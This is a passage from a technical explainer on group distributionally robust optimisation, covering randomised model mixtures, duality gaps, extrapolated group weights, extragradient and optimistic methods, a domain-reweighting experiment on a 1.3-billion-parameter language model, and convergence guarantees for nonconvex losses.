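| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, equal weights were slightly worse than ordinary training. They achieved most of the gain on the photographs, where group DRO also had a correction for small groups. These results don't establish a duality gap, since other fixed weights might have done better. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* acknowledges that fixed weights often work well in practice and calls for a theory to explain this.

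### Choosing between models at random

The models at w = 0.96 and w = −0.96 each have a risk of 0.002 for one group and 0.978 for the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin flip gives both groups an expected risk of (0.002 + 0.978)/2 = 0.490, which is below 0.632, the lowest worst-group risk that a single model can achieve. Under standard conditions, the best mixture of models achieves the max-min value, so the duality gap equals the most that randomising can reduce the worst group's expected risk.

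Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) showed how to build such a mixture by repeated training in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*. Each round applies the exponential update to the group weights, then trains a model on the weighted loss instead of taking a single step on w. After T rounds, the output is a uniformly random choice among the T models.

In the example, the first round weights the groups equally and might give w = 0.96. Group B's loss is then 0.978, so its weight rises and the second round gives a model near w = −0.96. Later rounds keep alternating between these two kinds of model, and the final mixture picks each kind with probability close to 1/2.

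For losses between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues proved that no group's expected risk under the mixture exceeds

ατ + √(2 log K / T)

Here τ is the min-max value, and each round of training finds a model whose weighted loss is at most α times the lowest possible, so α = 1 means exact minimisation. The proof first bounds the trained model's weighted loss in each round by ατ, which holds because the lowest weighted loss can't exceed τ. It then uses the exponential rule's guarantee that the average weighted loss over all rounds is at most √(2 log K / T) below the worst group's average loss. The bound still holds if τ is instead the value of the best mixture, which is 0.490 in the example.

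Diana and colleagues used almost the same algorithm for fairness and proved that log K/(2ε²) rounds are enough to get within ε of the best mixture. With four groups and ε = 0.05, that is about 280 rounds, each of which trains a model to completion. This count relies on a standard result for equal starting weights, but their algorithm starts from the groups' population shares. With those starting weights, the bound is about 920 rounds if the smallest group is 1% of the data. For their algorithm that caps every group's risk, the bound is nearly 17 million rounds, which is too many for the bound to be a useful guide in practice.

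The final mixture can contain far fewer models than there were training rounds. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses a linear programme to choose the best probabilities for the trained models. With m constraints on the model's performance, at most m + 1 models get a positive probability.

### What the mixtures achieved on data

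Diana and colleagues first tested linear regression, where each round can find the exact minimum. They predicted violent crime rates in 1,594 American communities, grouped by each community's largest racial group. Mostly Black communities began with the largest error and mostly white ones with the smallest. The algorithm reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02, with three groups nearly tied and mostly white communities at a slightly lower error. Randomising wasn't needed because the loss is convex here, so averaging the trained models' coefficients would give a single model that does at least as well for every group as choosing among those models at random.

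They also predicted re-offending within two years from arrest records in Broward County, Florida, with groups defined by race and by sex. The min-max mixture's largest group error was about 0.325, and some groups' errors were as low as 0.295. A rival method that equalised the errors left every group between 0.38 and 0.39. This comparison exaggerates how much equalising must raise the errors, since raising the other groups' errors to 0.325 would also have made them equal. All of these errors are on the training data.

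Chen and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and treated four versions of each image as the groups. When the versions had different backgrounds, fifty rounds of updating the weights gave an expected loss of 1.38 on the worst version, compared with 2.06 when the weights stayed equal and everything else was the same. When the versions had small random changes to the pixels, the loss was 1.29, compared with 1.30 for equal weights. The weights settled at similar values in every run, so fixed weights might have worked about as well on this task once the algorithm had found them.

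Cotter and colleagues repeated the digits task with a related method and saved 100 networks during training. Their linear programme assigned all the probability to one network, whose worst test error was 1.67%, compared with 1.92% for ordinary training on all four versions together. So randomising can have no visible benefit even when a task is nonconvex in the parameters.

### Can training solve each weighted problem?

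The guarantees depend on every round ending near the lowest possible weighted loss. Cotter and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and their practical version instead uses ordinary gradient training, which has no guarantee for nonconvex losses.

In the two-group example, suppose a round starts from the previous model, near w = 0.96, after the weight on group B has risen to 0.7. The best model is now near w = −0.98, with a weighted risk of 0.294. But small gradient steps stop at a local minimum at w ≈ 0.86, where the weighted risk is 0.684, about 2.3 times as high. Putting α = 2.3 into the bound gives a limit above 1, which is useless because no risk here can exceed 1. The local minimum disappears only when B's weight passes about 0.74. Restarting each round from several random points would solve the problem in this example, but a network with millions of parameters has far too many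 possible starting points to try them all.

The assumption can also fail for a simple model if the loss counts wrong answers. Diana and colleagues note that nobody can expect to minimise that loss exactly and efficiently, so they trained on a convex substitute such as cross-entropy. Their guarantee therefore covers the substitute loss rather than the error rate. On bank marketing data, the substitute loss and the error rate showed similar trade-offs between average and worst-group performance.

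Even perfect training in every round wouldn't make a good single model easy to find. Chen and colleagues constructed problems in which the best solution for any fixed weights is easy to compute, but finding a single near-optimal min-max solution is NP-hard, so no efficient method is believed to exist.

### Is a random decision fair?

If an organisation flips the coin once and uses the chosen model for everyone, one group in the example has a risk of 0.978 and the other has almost none. Each group's expected risk is 0.490 only before the flip. With more groups, the gap between expected risk and risk after the draw can be larger. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, describe a mixture of K models, each wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone else. Every group has an expected error of 1/K, but once a model is drawn, one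 group has an error of 1.

Flipping a fresh coin for each person avoids this. Both groups then have an average loss of about 0.490, but half the people in each have a loss of 0.978 and the other half 0.002, although the model has no information that distinguishes them. With the single model w = 0, everyone has a loss of 0.632. The coin flip is better under the min-max objective, which averages within groups, but w = 0 is better if the worst-treated individual matters.

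*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) adds that the same person may get different answers on different occasions, so a rejected loan applicant could apply again. A fixed rule that assigns each person to one of the models would prevent this, but according to the paper, an earlier rule of this kind typically gave similar people very different predictions. Cotter and colleagues say that random classifiers are often unacceptable in real applications and suggest averaging or voting instead.

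### When one flexible model can replace the mixture

Averaging the models' predictions works if the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, even when it is nonconvex in the parameters. The averaged prediction has a loss no higher than the models' average loss, so every group does at least as well as under the mixture. Chen and colleagues proved the same bound for this single averaged model. In their digits experiment, with their better training method, averaging the predictions of 50 networks lowered the worst loss on the background set from 1.31 to 0.34.

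Averaging doesn't help with the loss that levels off, because that loss is nonconvex in the prediction itself. The average of 0.96 and −0.96 is 0, where the risk is again 0.632. For yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong, Larsen and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about computation, there is in general no efficient way to find an equally good non-random classifier. But they found an efficient method for cases where people with the same inputs have the same chance of each true answer, whatever their group.

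The averaged model usually lies outside the original class. Averaging the outputs of fifty networks, for example, gives one network about fifty times as large. But if the class is flexible enough to approximate such averages, the duality gap is small. Suppose that for any average of the class's predictions, some model in the class comes within ν of it, on average over each group, and that changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most M. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the gap is at most Mν. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, proved a similar bound for minimising average risk under limits on group risks, with an extra factor that grows as the limits become harder to meet. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, describe sets of neural networks as "almost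 convex" in this sense, because one larger network can reproduce a mixture of a few smaller ones.

Chamon and colleagues also cover classification losses that are nonconvex in the prediction, if no single input value has positive probability and the model class can combine any two models by using one for some inputs and the other for the rest. To see why this helps, suppose the model in the two-group example also receives an irrelevant number for each person, such as their time of birth in milliseconds. A flexible model could predict 0.96 when the number is even and −0.96 when it is odd. Both groups would then have a risk of about 0.490 without a coin flip. Like randomising, though, this treats people differently for no good reason.

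A small gap doesn't guarantee that training with fixed weights will find the right model. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) points out that a bound on the gap only compares two values, and that showing a minimiser of the weighted loss comes close to meeting the limits requires further conditions. In the extreme case, a network fits every training example perfectly. Its group risks on the training data are then all zero, so there is no gap, and all positive weights give the same minimisers. Such a network can still do badly on new examples from the worst group, which is why group DRO needed strong regularisation in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

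## Why extrapolate the group weights, and why not the model's parameters?

No fixed group weights lead training to w = 0 in the two-group example, so the weights have to change along with the model. But changing weights can overshoot, and the model and the weights can then circle the solution without reaching it. Extrapolating the weights is a cheap way to damp this motion. For the step on w, training replaces λ with

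λ̃ = λ + θ(λ − previous λ)

where θ is zero or positive. A group whose weight is rising then counts for slightly more than its current weight, and a group whose weight is falling counts for slightly less.

### Why the model and the weights go round in circles

The motion is easiest to see with the straight-line risks from the previous section, R_A(w) = (1+w)/2 and R_B(w) = (1−w)/2. If p is the weight on group A and q = p − 1/2, the weighted risk is 1/2 + wq. The min-max solution is w = q = 0.

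Suppose w starts at 0.2 and groups A and B have equal weights. A's risk is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so A's weight rises, which pushes w down. When w reaches 0 the risks are equal, but by then A has well over half the weight, so w keeps falling. B's risk is now higher and A's weight starts to drop, but w keeps falling until B has more than half the weight. By then w is near −0.2, and the same thing happens in the other direction. With a step size of 0.1 for both w and the group weights q, a full cycle takes about 63 steps, and the worst-group risk keeps swinging between 0.5 and 0.6.

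Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed this game because similar oscillations are a problem for image generators trained against a second network. The cycling happens even with exact gradients, so noise isn't the cause. They showed that if training updates w and q simultaneously, each from the other's old value, every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η², where η is the step size. At η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps. If the updates alternate, as in group DRO, the distance stays bounded but doesn't shrink to zero.

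The determinant of the update is the factor by which one step multiplies the area of a small patch of (w, q) values. It is 1 + η² for simultaneous updates and exactly 1 for alternating ones, which *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) describes as preserving volume. Neither kind of update shrinks the patch, so the patch can't converge to a single point.

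### What averaging can repair

A simple remedy is to average w over the whole run, since the positive and negative halves of each cycle nearly cancel and the average approaches 0. Gidel and colleagues proved that with alternating updates, the average's distance from the solution shrinks at a rate of 1/T over T steps. With simultaneous updates, the average diverges too. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a 1/T rate for alternating updates in games of this kind where the solution lies strictly inside the allowed region, so that no weight is zero.

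Averaging the parameters works for any convex loss because the averaged model's worst-group risk is at most the average of the worst-group risks of the models being averaged. This is why Sagawa and colleagues' guarantee for convex losses applies to the averaged parameters.

There is no such guarantee for a nonconvex model. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, and predicts their product for everyone, and the right answer is always 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but their average, (0, 0), predicts 0 and has a squared loss of 1. Neural networks have many such equivalent settings, for example because swapping two hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of Single-Call Stochastic Extra-Gradient Methods*, give the same reason for studying the last point an algorithm reaches instead of the average.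 In the two-group example, averaging w = 0.96 and w = −0.96 gives the min-max solution only because the example is symmetric.

The last model can be preferable to an averaged one even when the loss is convex. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, point out that averaging can destroy useful structure, such as most parameters being zero, and that the last point often performs much better in practice. It therefore makes sense to stop the cycling rather than average over it.

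### The spiral in the two-group example

The two-group example with the loss that levels off behaves worse than the straight-line one. At w = 0, as before, the slopes are −2/e for A and +2/e for B, and the equally weighted risk has a second derivative of −2/e. Let η be the step size for w and γ the step size for the weight on A, and use plain gradient ascent for the weight instead of the exponential update. For small values of w and q, one round of alternating updates is approximately:

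new w = (1 + 2η/e) w + (4η/e) q

new q = q − (4γ/e) × new w

In the first line, the factor 1 + 2η/e moves w away from 0, because w = 0 is a local maximum of the equally weighted risk. The term with q moves w towards group A's value of 1 when A has extra weight. The second line lowers A's weight when w is positive, because A then has the lower risk.

Substituting the first line into the second gives an update matrix with rows (1 + 2η/e, 4η/e) and (−(4γ/e)(1 + 2η/e), 1 − 16ηγ/e²). Its determinant is 1 + 2η/e, which exceeds 1 for every positive η and doesn't depend on γ. The area of any small patch of points therefore grows at every step, so no choice of step sizes makes the solution stable. For moderate step sizes, the iterates spiral outward. If η is small and γ is less than about η/16, w moves away without circling.

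Squared loss, by contrast, has a second derivative of +2, so the determinant is 1 − 2η, and with small steps the motion spirals inwards without extrapolation. The straight-line risks have no curvature and lie exactly between these two cases.

Now use extrapolated weights in the step on w. The last change in q was −(4γ/e)w, so extrapolation adds −θ(4γ/e)w to q. This reduces the new w by 16θηγ/e² times the old w, and the determinant becomes

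1 + 2η/e − 16θηγ/e²

It falls below 1 once θγ exceeds e/8, or about 0.34. The motion then dies out if η is small enough. The table shows the case η = 0.1 and γ = 0.5.

| θ | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | grows 3.6% |
| 0.5 | grows 1.0% |
| 1 | shrinks 1.7% |
| 2 | shrinks 7.4% |
| 6 | shrinks 25% |
| 10 | shrinks 11% |
| 20 | grows 15% |

More extrapolation helps up to a point, after which convergence slows and the updates eventually become unstable again. At θ = 20, the parameter step would have to be below about 0.093 to keep the updates stable.

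This illustration assumes exact gradients and a start very close to the solution, so we can't tell from it whether a run that begins near w = 0.96 would get there. The threshold also depends on the update rule. Near equal weights, an exponential update changes p by only a quarter as much as plain gradient ascent with the same step size, so θ times its step size would have to exceed about 1.36. Small weight steps require a large θ, which must be above 34 for plain gradient ascent with γ = 0.01.

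### Extrapolation as a penalty

There is a simple reason why extrapolation has this effect. In the two-group example, the last change in p was γ times the difference between the groups' current risks. The extrapolated weight on A is therefore

p + θγ(R_A(w) − R_B(w))

Taking a gradient step on w with this weight is the same as using the ordinary weight p and adding a penalty to the weighted risk:

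(θγ/2)(R_A(w) − R_B(w))²

At w = 0, the penalty contributes 16θγ/e² to the second derivative and the risks contribute −2/e. When θγ exceeds e/8, the sum is positive, and the local maximum becomes a local minimum.

Penalising the gap between groups doesn't move this solution, even though the min-max objective doesn't include that gap, because the groups are tied there and the penalty is zero. If group B had the higher risk at the solution and all the weight, the weights would stop changing and extrapolation would add nothing, so the method doesn't force equal risks on groups that aren't tied for worst.

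Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved a general version of this for constrained training, which minimises a loss subject to limits on other quantities. Constrained training methods usually attach a multiplier to each limit and raise it while the model violates that limit. The augmented Lagrangian method also adds a squared penalty for violations. For constraints that must hold exactly, they showed that extrapolating only the multipliers produces the same sequence of model parameters as the augmented Lagrangian method, given matching settings and starting points. This also holds when Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, updates the parameters, because both methods give it the same gradients.

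We can write group DRO as a constrained problem by minimising a cap t on every group's risk, as in the linear regression method above, with the group weights as the multipliers. For inequality constraints like these, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved only that the two methods are stable at the same solutions, under standard conditions. With enough extrapolation and small enough steps, a run that starts close to a well-behaved local solution converges to it, even where descent-ascent without extrapolation would move away. This happens in the two-group example, where the required amount of extrapolation is e/8.

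For a real model, nobody knows the required amount of extrapolation in advance, because it depends on the curvature at a solution that training hasn't yet found. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also warn that too much extrapolation makes the problem badly conditioned, so it needs very different step sizes in different directions. The lower rows of the table show the result. The equivalence also fails if training takes several steps on w between weight updates, because only the first step includes the effect of the penalty.

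### From extragradient to extrapolated weights

The idea dates back to at least 1976, when Korpelevich noted in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems* that the gradient method always converges for the most important classes of minimisation problems, but converges for min-max problems only under very restrictive assumptions. The extragradient method first takes a trial step for both players. It then computes the gradient at the trial point, returns to the starting point and takes the real step using that gradient. In the straight-line example, the trial step shows that w is about to overshoot.

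Gidel and colleagues report that Korpelevich credited an earlier form of the idea to Polyak, who proposed in 1963 to extrapolate "prices" to make them stable. Prices in economics act as multipliers, as group weights do here, so Polyak's proposal applied to the same side of the problem as extrapolating the group weights.

The extragradient method needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed to train a large network. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, removed the second gradient. According to Hsieh and colleagues, Popov's method takes the trial step with the gradient saved from the previous trial point, so each step computes only one new gradient. Gidel and colleagues rediscovered this as "extrapolation from the past". Versions of it are now called optimistic gradient, although Hsieh and colleagues warn that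 the literature also uses "optimistic" for the original extragradient method. They list three main single-gradient versions and show that these produce the same points if the step size is constant and the variables are unconstrained. Group weights are constrained, so the versions can differ for them.

de Montbrun and Renault (2022), in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, proved that the optimistic method converges exponentially fast for every game in which the objective is linear in each player's variables and neither player has constraints, provided the step sizes are suitable. This covers the straight-line example if we ignore the limits on w and p.

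Chambolle and Pock's 2011 primal-dual algorithm updates the two players in turn and extrapolates only one of them. Hsieh and colleagues describe it as a one-sided, alternating variant of the optimistic family. Extrapolating one player is enough because the second update already uses the first player's new position, so it needs no prediction. The usual version extrapolates the minimising player, but the roles can be swapped. If the group weights are extrapolated instead, the algorithm updates the model first, using predicted weights, and then updates the weights using the new model.

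The table compares the methods for K groups. The last column gives the final distance from the solution in the straight-line example, divided by the starting distance.

| Method | Gradients in w per step | Extra storage | Distance after 100 steps, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous updates | 1 | none | 1.64 |
| Alternating updates | 1 | none | about 1 |
| Extragradient | 2 | a copy of w and K weights | about 0.6 |
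| Optimistic, both players | 1 | a vector the size of w and K numbers | about 0.6 |
| Alternating, extrapolated weights (θ = 1) | 1 | K numbers | about 0.6 |

In this example, extrapolating only the group weights damps the cycling as well as methods that also look ahead in the model's parameters w do. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, adds that the extragradient method must return the variables to their allowed region twice per step. This is trivial for group weights, which are just a few numbers that must be nonnegative and sum to one.

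In the convex case, extragradient methods also have guarantees for the last point. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan list several results in which the last point's error shrinks like 1/√T, compared with 1/T for the average. They prove a slightly faster rate than 1/√T for a version that sets its own step sizes, and their tests include min-max group fairness.

*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (2020) argues that earlier results don't justify the plain extragradient method when gradients are noisy, and it uses a larger step for looking ahead than for updating. Extrapolated group weights are also sensitive to noise, because they give the latest batch extra influence. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the measured difference between two groups' risks moves the extrapolated weight by 0.1 instead of 0.05. The moving averages in STaR-DRO and Prompt-GDRO reduce noise but make the weights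 respond later, which tends to worsen overshooting, so a method that uses both extrapolation and averaging has to trade noise against overshooting.

### Memory and Adam

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* gives two practical reasons to extrapolate the group weights rather than the model's parameters. Extrapolating the parameters, as an earlier algorithm for a related problem did, requires keeping the previous parameters as well as the current ones. According to the paper, it is also unclear how to combine parameter extrapolation with optimisers such as Adam.

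At four bytes per parameter, keeping a second copy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes an extra 5.2 gigabytes of memory, while keeping the previous group weights for six groups takes 24 bytes. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the extra copy would take 280 gigabytes, and the group weights would still take 24 bytes.

Whether an extra 5.2 gigabytes matters depends on the hardware. Adam already stores two running averages for every parameter, so with the parameters and their gradient there are four vectors of 5.2 gigabytes, or 20.8 in total, before counting the intermediate results of the computation. A second copy of the parameters would add a quarter to this. The language-model test described below used four processors with 80 gigabytes each, so the copy might well have fitted. Memory is a stronger argument against the copy when the model is much larger.

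Extrapolating the model's parameters, w, would mean changing Adam. Adam scales each parameter's step using running averages of its past gradients and squared gradients, so a method that looks ahead in w has to specify whether the trial step uses the same scaling and whether gradients from trial points enter the averages. Gidel and colleagues worked out versions of Adam with extrapolation and used them to train image generators, so the combination is possible. Extrapolating the group weights only changes how much each group's loss counts before Adam receives the gradient. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also favour extrapolating only the multipliers, because training procedures for large models are highly specialised and few people want to rebuild them just to change how the multipliers are updated.

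### What ALEXR extrapolates

Not every method with extrapolation "for the dual variable" avoids storing old parameters. Wang and Yang (2025), in *A Near-Optimal Single-Loop Stochastic Algorithm for Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization*, describe their algorithm, ALEXR, in those words, but it extrapolates the groups' estimated losses, not their weights. At each step it samples some of the groups and a batch of examples from each. It then computes

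loss now + θ(loss now − loss at the previous parameters)

on the same batch, and uses the result to update that group's dual variable, which plays the role of its weight.

With exact losses, plain gradient ascent and no limits on the weights, extrapolating the losses has the same effect as extrapolating the weights. The two differ when the losses are estimated from samples. ALEXR evaluates the current and previous models on the same examples, so much of the noise from the choice of examples cancels when it subtracts one loss from the other. It can't reuse the loss measured at the last step because it may not have sampled that group then. It therefore has to keep the previous parameters, which take another 5.2 gigabytes for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and evaluate the loss a second time on each batch, though it doesn't need a second gradient.

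ALEXR can drop the extrapolation by setting θ = 0, which avoids both overheads. Wang and Yang proved that this doesn't worsen the convergence rate if the groups' losses have kinks. If the losses are smooth, θ = 1 gives a better bound, because part of the bound then shrinks as the algorithm samples more groups per step. All of these results assume convex losses.

ALEXR also draws a separate batch from each sampled group for the step on w. This removes the small bias that standard group DRO has in that step.

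Wang and Yang tested ALEXR with linear models on census records divided into 83 groups and celebrity photographs divided into 160. Since a single worst group may be an outlier, they aimed to improve the worst 10% or 15% of groups. For the worst 10%, test accuracy was:

| Method | Census records | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71% | 2.75% |
| Group DRO, adapted to this objective | 51.46% | 66.40% |
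| SOX | 56.34% | 75.04% |
| ALEXR | 56.58% | 75.79% |

SOX, a closely related earlier algorithm, keeps a moving average of each group's loss without extrapolating it. ALEXR scored 66.80% and SOX 66.46% on average across both datasets and both shares of groups. The gap is about a third of a point, and extrapolation may account for even less than that, since the algorithms also differ in other ways. Most of ALEXR's advantage over group DRO must come from features it shares with SOX.

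### When an extrapolated weight is negative

Extrapolated weights still sum to one, but some can be negative. If a group's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and θ = 1, its extrapolated weight is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The next step on w then includes a small push to raise that group's loss.

A negative weight can also make a convex problem nonconvex. For example, the risks R_A(w) = 10w² and R_B(w) = (w−1)² are both convex, and any ordinary weighting of them gives a curve that bends upwards and has a lowest point. With weights of −0.2 and 1.2, the sum is −0.8w² − 2.4w + 1.2, which bends downwards and so has no minimum.

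A negative group weight breaks a standard step in convergence proofs. A convex risk never falls below its tangent line, so the gradient at the current model gives a lower bound on the risk at the solution. A proof usually multiplies each group's bound by the group's weight and adds the results. A negative weight reverses that group's inequality, so the sum may no longer be a valid bound.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* avoids this problem by changing the order of the steps. The proof first applies the lower bound to each group using the true weights, which are never negative. It then introduces the extrapolated weights only in the terms that are linear in the model's movement, where their sign doesn't matter. This leaves an error that depends on how much the weights and the model have just moved, and the proof has to show that these errors stay small in total. The risks are also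 nonconvex here, so the tangent bound holds only with a further error, which the paper controls using the special structure of a single neuron, the only kind of model the theorem covers.

Extrapolated weights should rarely be negative if the weights change slowly. With θ = 1, a group's extrapolated weight is negative only if its actual weight more than halves in one step. In the paper's algorithm, θ is the ratio of two successive step sizes and never exceeds 1. Some programs use the weights to set each group's share of a batch. A share can't be negative, so these programs would have to replace any negative value before drawing the data.

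### A test on a language model

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* also includes a small experiment on a much larger model than its theory covers. The groups are data domains, or sources of text such as Wikipedia. In earlier work, DoReMi (2023) showed that adjusting the mixture of domains can improve the pre-training of language models. Sheared LLaMA (2024) cut a 7-billion-parameter model to 1.3 billion parameters and used an exponential update to adjust the mixture as training continued.

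The researchers started from the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared LLaMA model and continued its training on six domains of the RedPajama dataset, leaving out a seventh, books, which was no longer publicly available. They did two runs that differed only in how the group weights were updated. One kept the exponential update, which the paper labels DoReMi, and the other used their own update, PD-KL, which extrapolates the group weights and adds the KL penalty described earlier.

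After 92.4 million tokens (pieces of text), the mean accuracy over 11 tasks was 48.91% with the exponential update and 49.87% with PD-KL. PD-KL was ahead at most checkpoints, by 0.04 to 0.96 percentage points. It reached 47.87% after 33.6 million tokens, and the exponential update took at least one and a half times as long to reach that level.

The difference of 0.96 points at the end comes mainly from one task:

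| Task | Exponential update | PD-KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 56.39 | 63.64 | +7.25 |
| LAMBADA | 48.61 | 50.63 | +2.02 |
| PIQA | 70.78 | 71.87 | +1.09 |
| WinoGrande | 54.22 | 55.25 | +1.03 |
| SciQ | 85.00 | 85.90 | +0.90 |
| ARC-C | 29.95 | 30.38 | +0.43 |
| WSC | 36.54 | 36.54 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | 54.78 | 54.62 | −0.16 |
| ARC-E | 50.00 | 49.83 | −0.17 |
| LogiQA | 28.11 | 27.80 | −0.31 |
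| TruthfulQA | 23.62 | 22.15 | −1.47 |

BoolQ accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The average gain over the other ten tasks is only 0.34 points; five improved, four got worse and one didn't change. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A change in how readily the model answers "yes" could move the score by several points without any improvement in understanding.

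We can't tell from the experiment whether extrapolation helped, because the researchers introduced it together with the KL penalty. The penalty alone might have produced the gain by keeping the mixture more even. A third run with the penalty but no extrapolation would have separated their effects. The researchers call the results a preliminary exploration, not a comprehensive test.

The experiment also doesn't measure the loss on the worst domain, which group DRO is supposed to reduce. Its groups are kinds of text rather than people, and its scores are averages over general tasks. A better average could come with a higher or lower loss on the worst domain.

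## What can be guaranteed for a general nonconvex loss?

The proof for extrapolated group weights covers only a single neuron, and most other guarantees so far either require convex losses or assume that training can solve each weighted problem. For a general smooth nonconvex loss, training can provably reach a point where small parameter changes barely lower the worst-group risk. Getting there can take far more sampled gradients than ordinary training needs for the same accuracy, and the worst-group risk at that point may still be high.

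### Why not guarantee the best model?

Even with one group, where the min-max problem is ordinary training, no method is guaranteed to find the best model efficiently. Suppose a model has d parameters, each between 0 and 1, and its risk is 1 everywhere except for a smooth dip to 0 inside one small cube with sides of 0.1. Outside that cube the gradient is zero, so a measurement there doesn't show where the dip is. The parameter space holds 10^d such cubes, so with 20 parameters a method would have to try about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them on average. Real losses are rarely this hard to minimise, but a guarantee for all smooth losses has to cover this one too.

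A small gradient is a more realistic aim. Let L be the smoothness constant, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. A gradient step of size 1/L then lowers the risk by at least the gradient's squared length divided by 2L. While the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers the risk by at least ε²/(2L). If the starting risk is at most Δ above the lowest possible risk, there can be at most 2LΔ/ε² such steps. With L = 2, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 400 steps, however many parameters the model has.

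Sampled gradients are noisy, and reducing the noise to ε means averaging about 1/ε² of them at every step. The total number of sampled gradients is then about 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) cites earlier proofs that neither rate can be improved for smooth nonconvex losses in general.

### Measuring progress at a kink

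With several groups, Φ has a kink wherever the worst group changes. In the two-group example with the loss that levels off, the slope of Φ jumps from −0.736 to 0.736 at the min-max solution, w = 0, and is still 0.717 at w = 0.025. A test that requires a small gradient would therefore reject every point near the solution.

The usual remedy is to measure the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of Φ:

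M(w) = min over v of [ Φ(v) + L‖v − w‖² ]

M(w) is the minimum over v of the worst-group risk Φ(v) plus a penalty for the distance between v and w. The penalty outweighs any downward curvature in Φ, so there is always exactly one minimiser, ŵ. The gradient of M at w is 2L(w − ŵ).

Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, use a standard result to interpret this gradient. If its length is at most ε, then w is within ε/(2L) of ŵ, and Φ has a subgradient at ŵ of length at most ε. For group risks, a subgradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the groups tied for the highest risk. So at ŵ some weighted average of those groups' gradients is close to zero, and no small move from ŵ would noticeably help all of them at once.

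L is about 2 in the two-group example. When w is within 0.18 of zero, ŵ is exactly 0 and the envelope's gradient is 4w. The gradient is 0.1 at w = 0.025 and shrinks steadily to zero as w approaches the solution.

### Stationarity of the game

Some guarantees concern the pair (w, λ) instead of Φ. A pair is game-stationary if small changes to w barely lower the weighted risk and small changes to λ barely raise it. Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, treat this criterion and the one for Φ separately and list group robust learning as an application.

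For group weights, the condition on λ requires that all groups with positive weight have nearly the same risk and that no group with zero weight has a noticeably higher one. Weights can nearly maximise the weighted risk and still fail this condition. For example, if two groups have risks of 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 0.999 and 0.001, the weighted risk is within 0.0004 of the worst-group risk, but the weights miss the condition by 0.28 because the easier group still has a positive weight. The exponential update never sets a weight to exactly zero, so its weights might need rounding to meet the condition.

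For w, however, game stationarity is the weaker criterion. Suppose two groups have risks 0.5 + 0.1w and 0.5 − 0.1w, the model's other parameters make L = 1, and training stops at w = 0.1 with equal weights. The weighted risk doesn't depend on w, and the two risks are 0.51 and 0.49, so w and the weights together miss game stationarity by only 0.014. The gradient of the Moreau envelope is 0.1, about seven times as large, because moving w towards zero would lower the worst-group risk at that rate.

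In general, game stationarity at level ε only guarantees that the envelope's gradient is at most about 2.4√(Lε) when ε is small. Guaranteeing a gradient of at most ε this way would require game stationarity at a level of order ε². Someone who cares about the worst-off group should therefore look for a guarantee about Φ itself.

### The cost in sampled gradients

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, simplify an analysis they first published in 2020. They showed that stochastic descent-ascent needs about 1/ε⁸ sampled gradients to make the envelope's gradient smaller than ε, if w takes much smaller steps than λ. Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, proved the same rate for the exponential update that group DRO uses. Their risks measure how often a model ranks a negative example from one group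 above a positive example from the same or another group.

Later methods reduced this to 1/ε⁶ by adding a penalty on the distance between w and a reference point. A strong enough penalty makes the weighted risk convex in w. SAPD+ solves each penalised problem to a set accuracy before moving the reference point, so it has nested loops.

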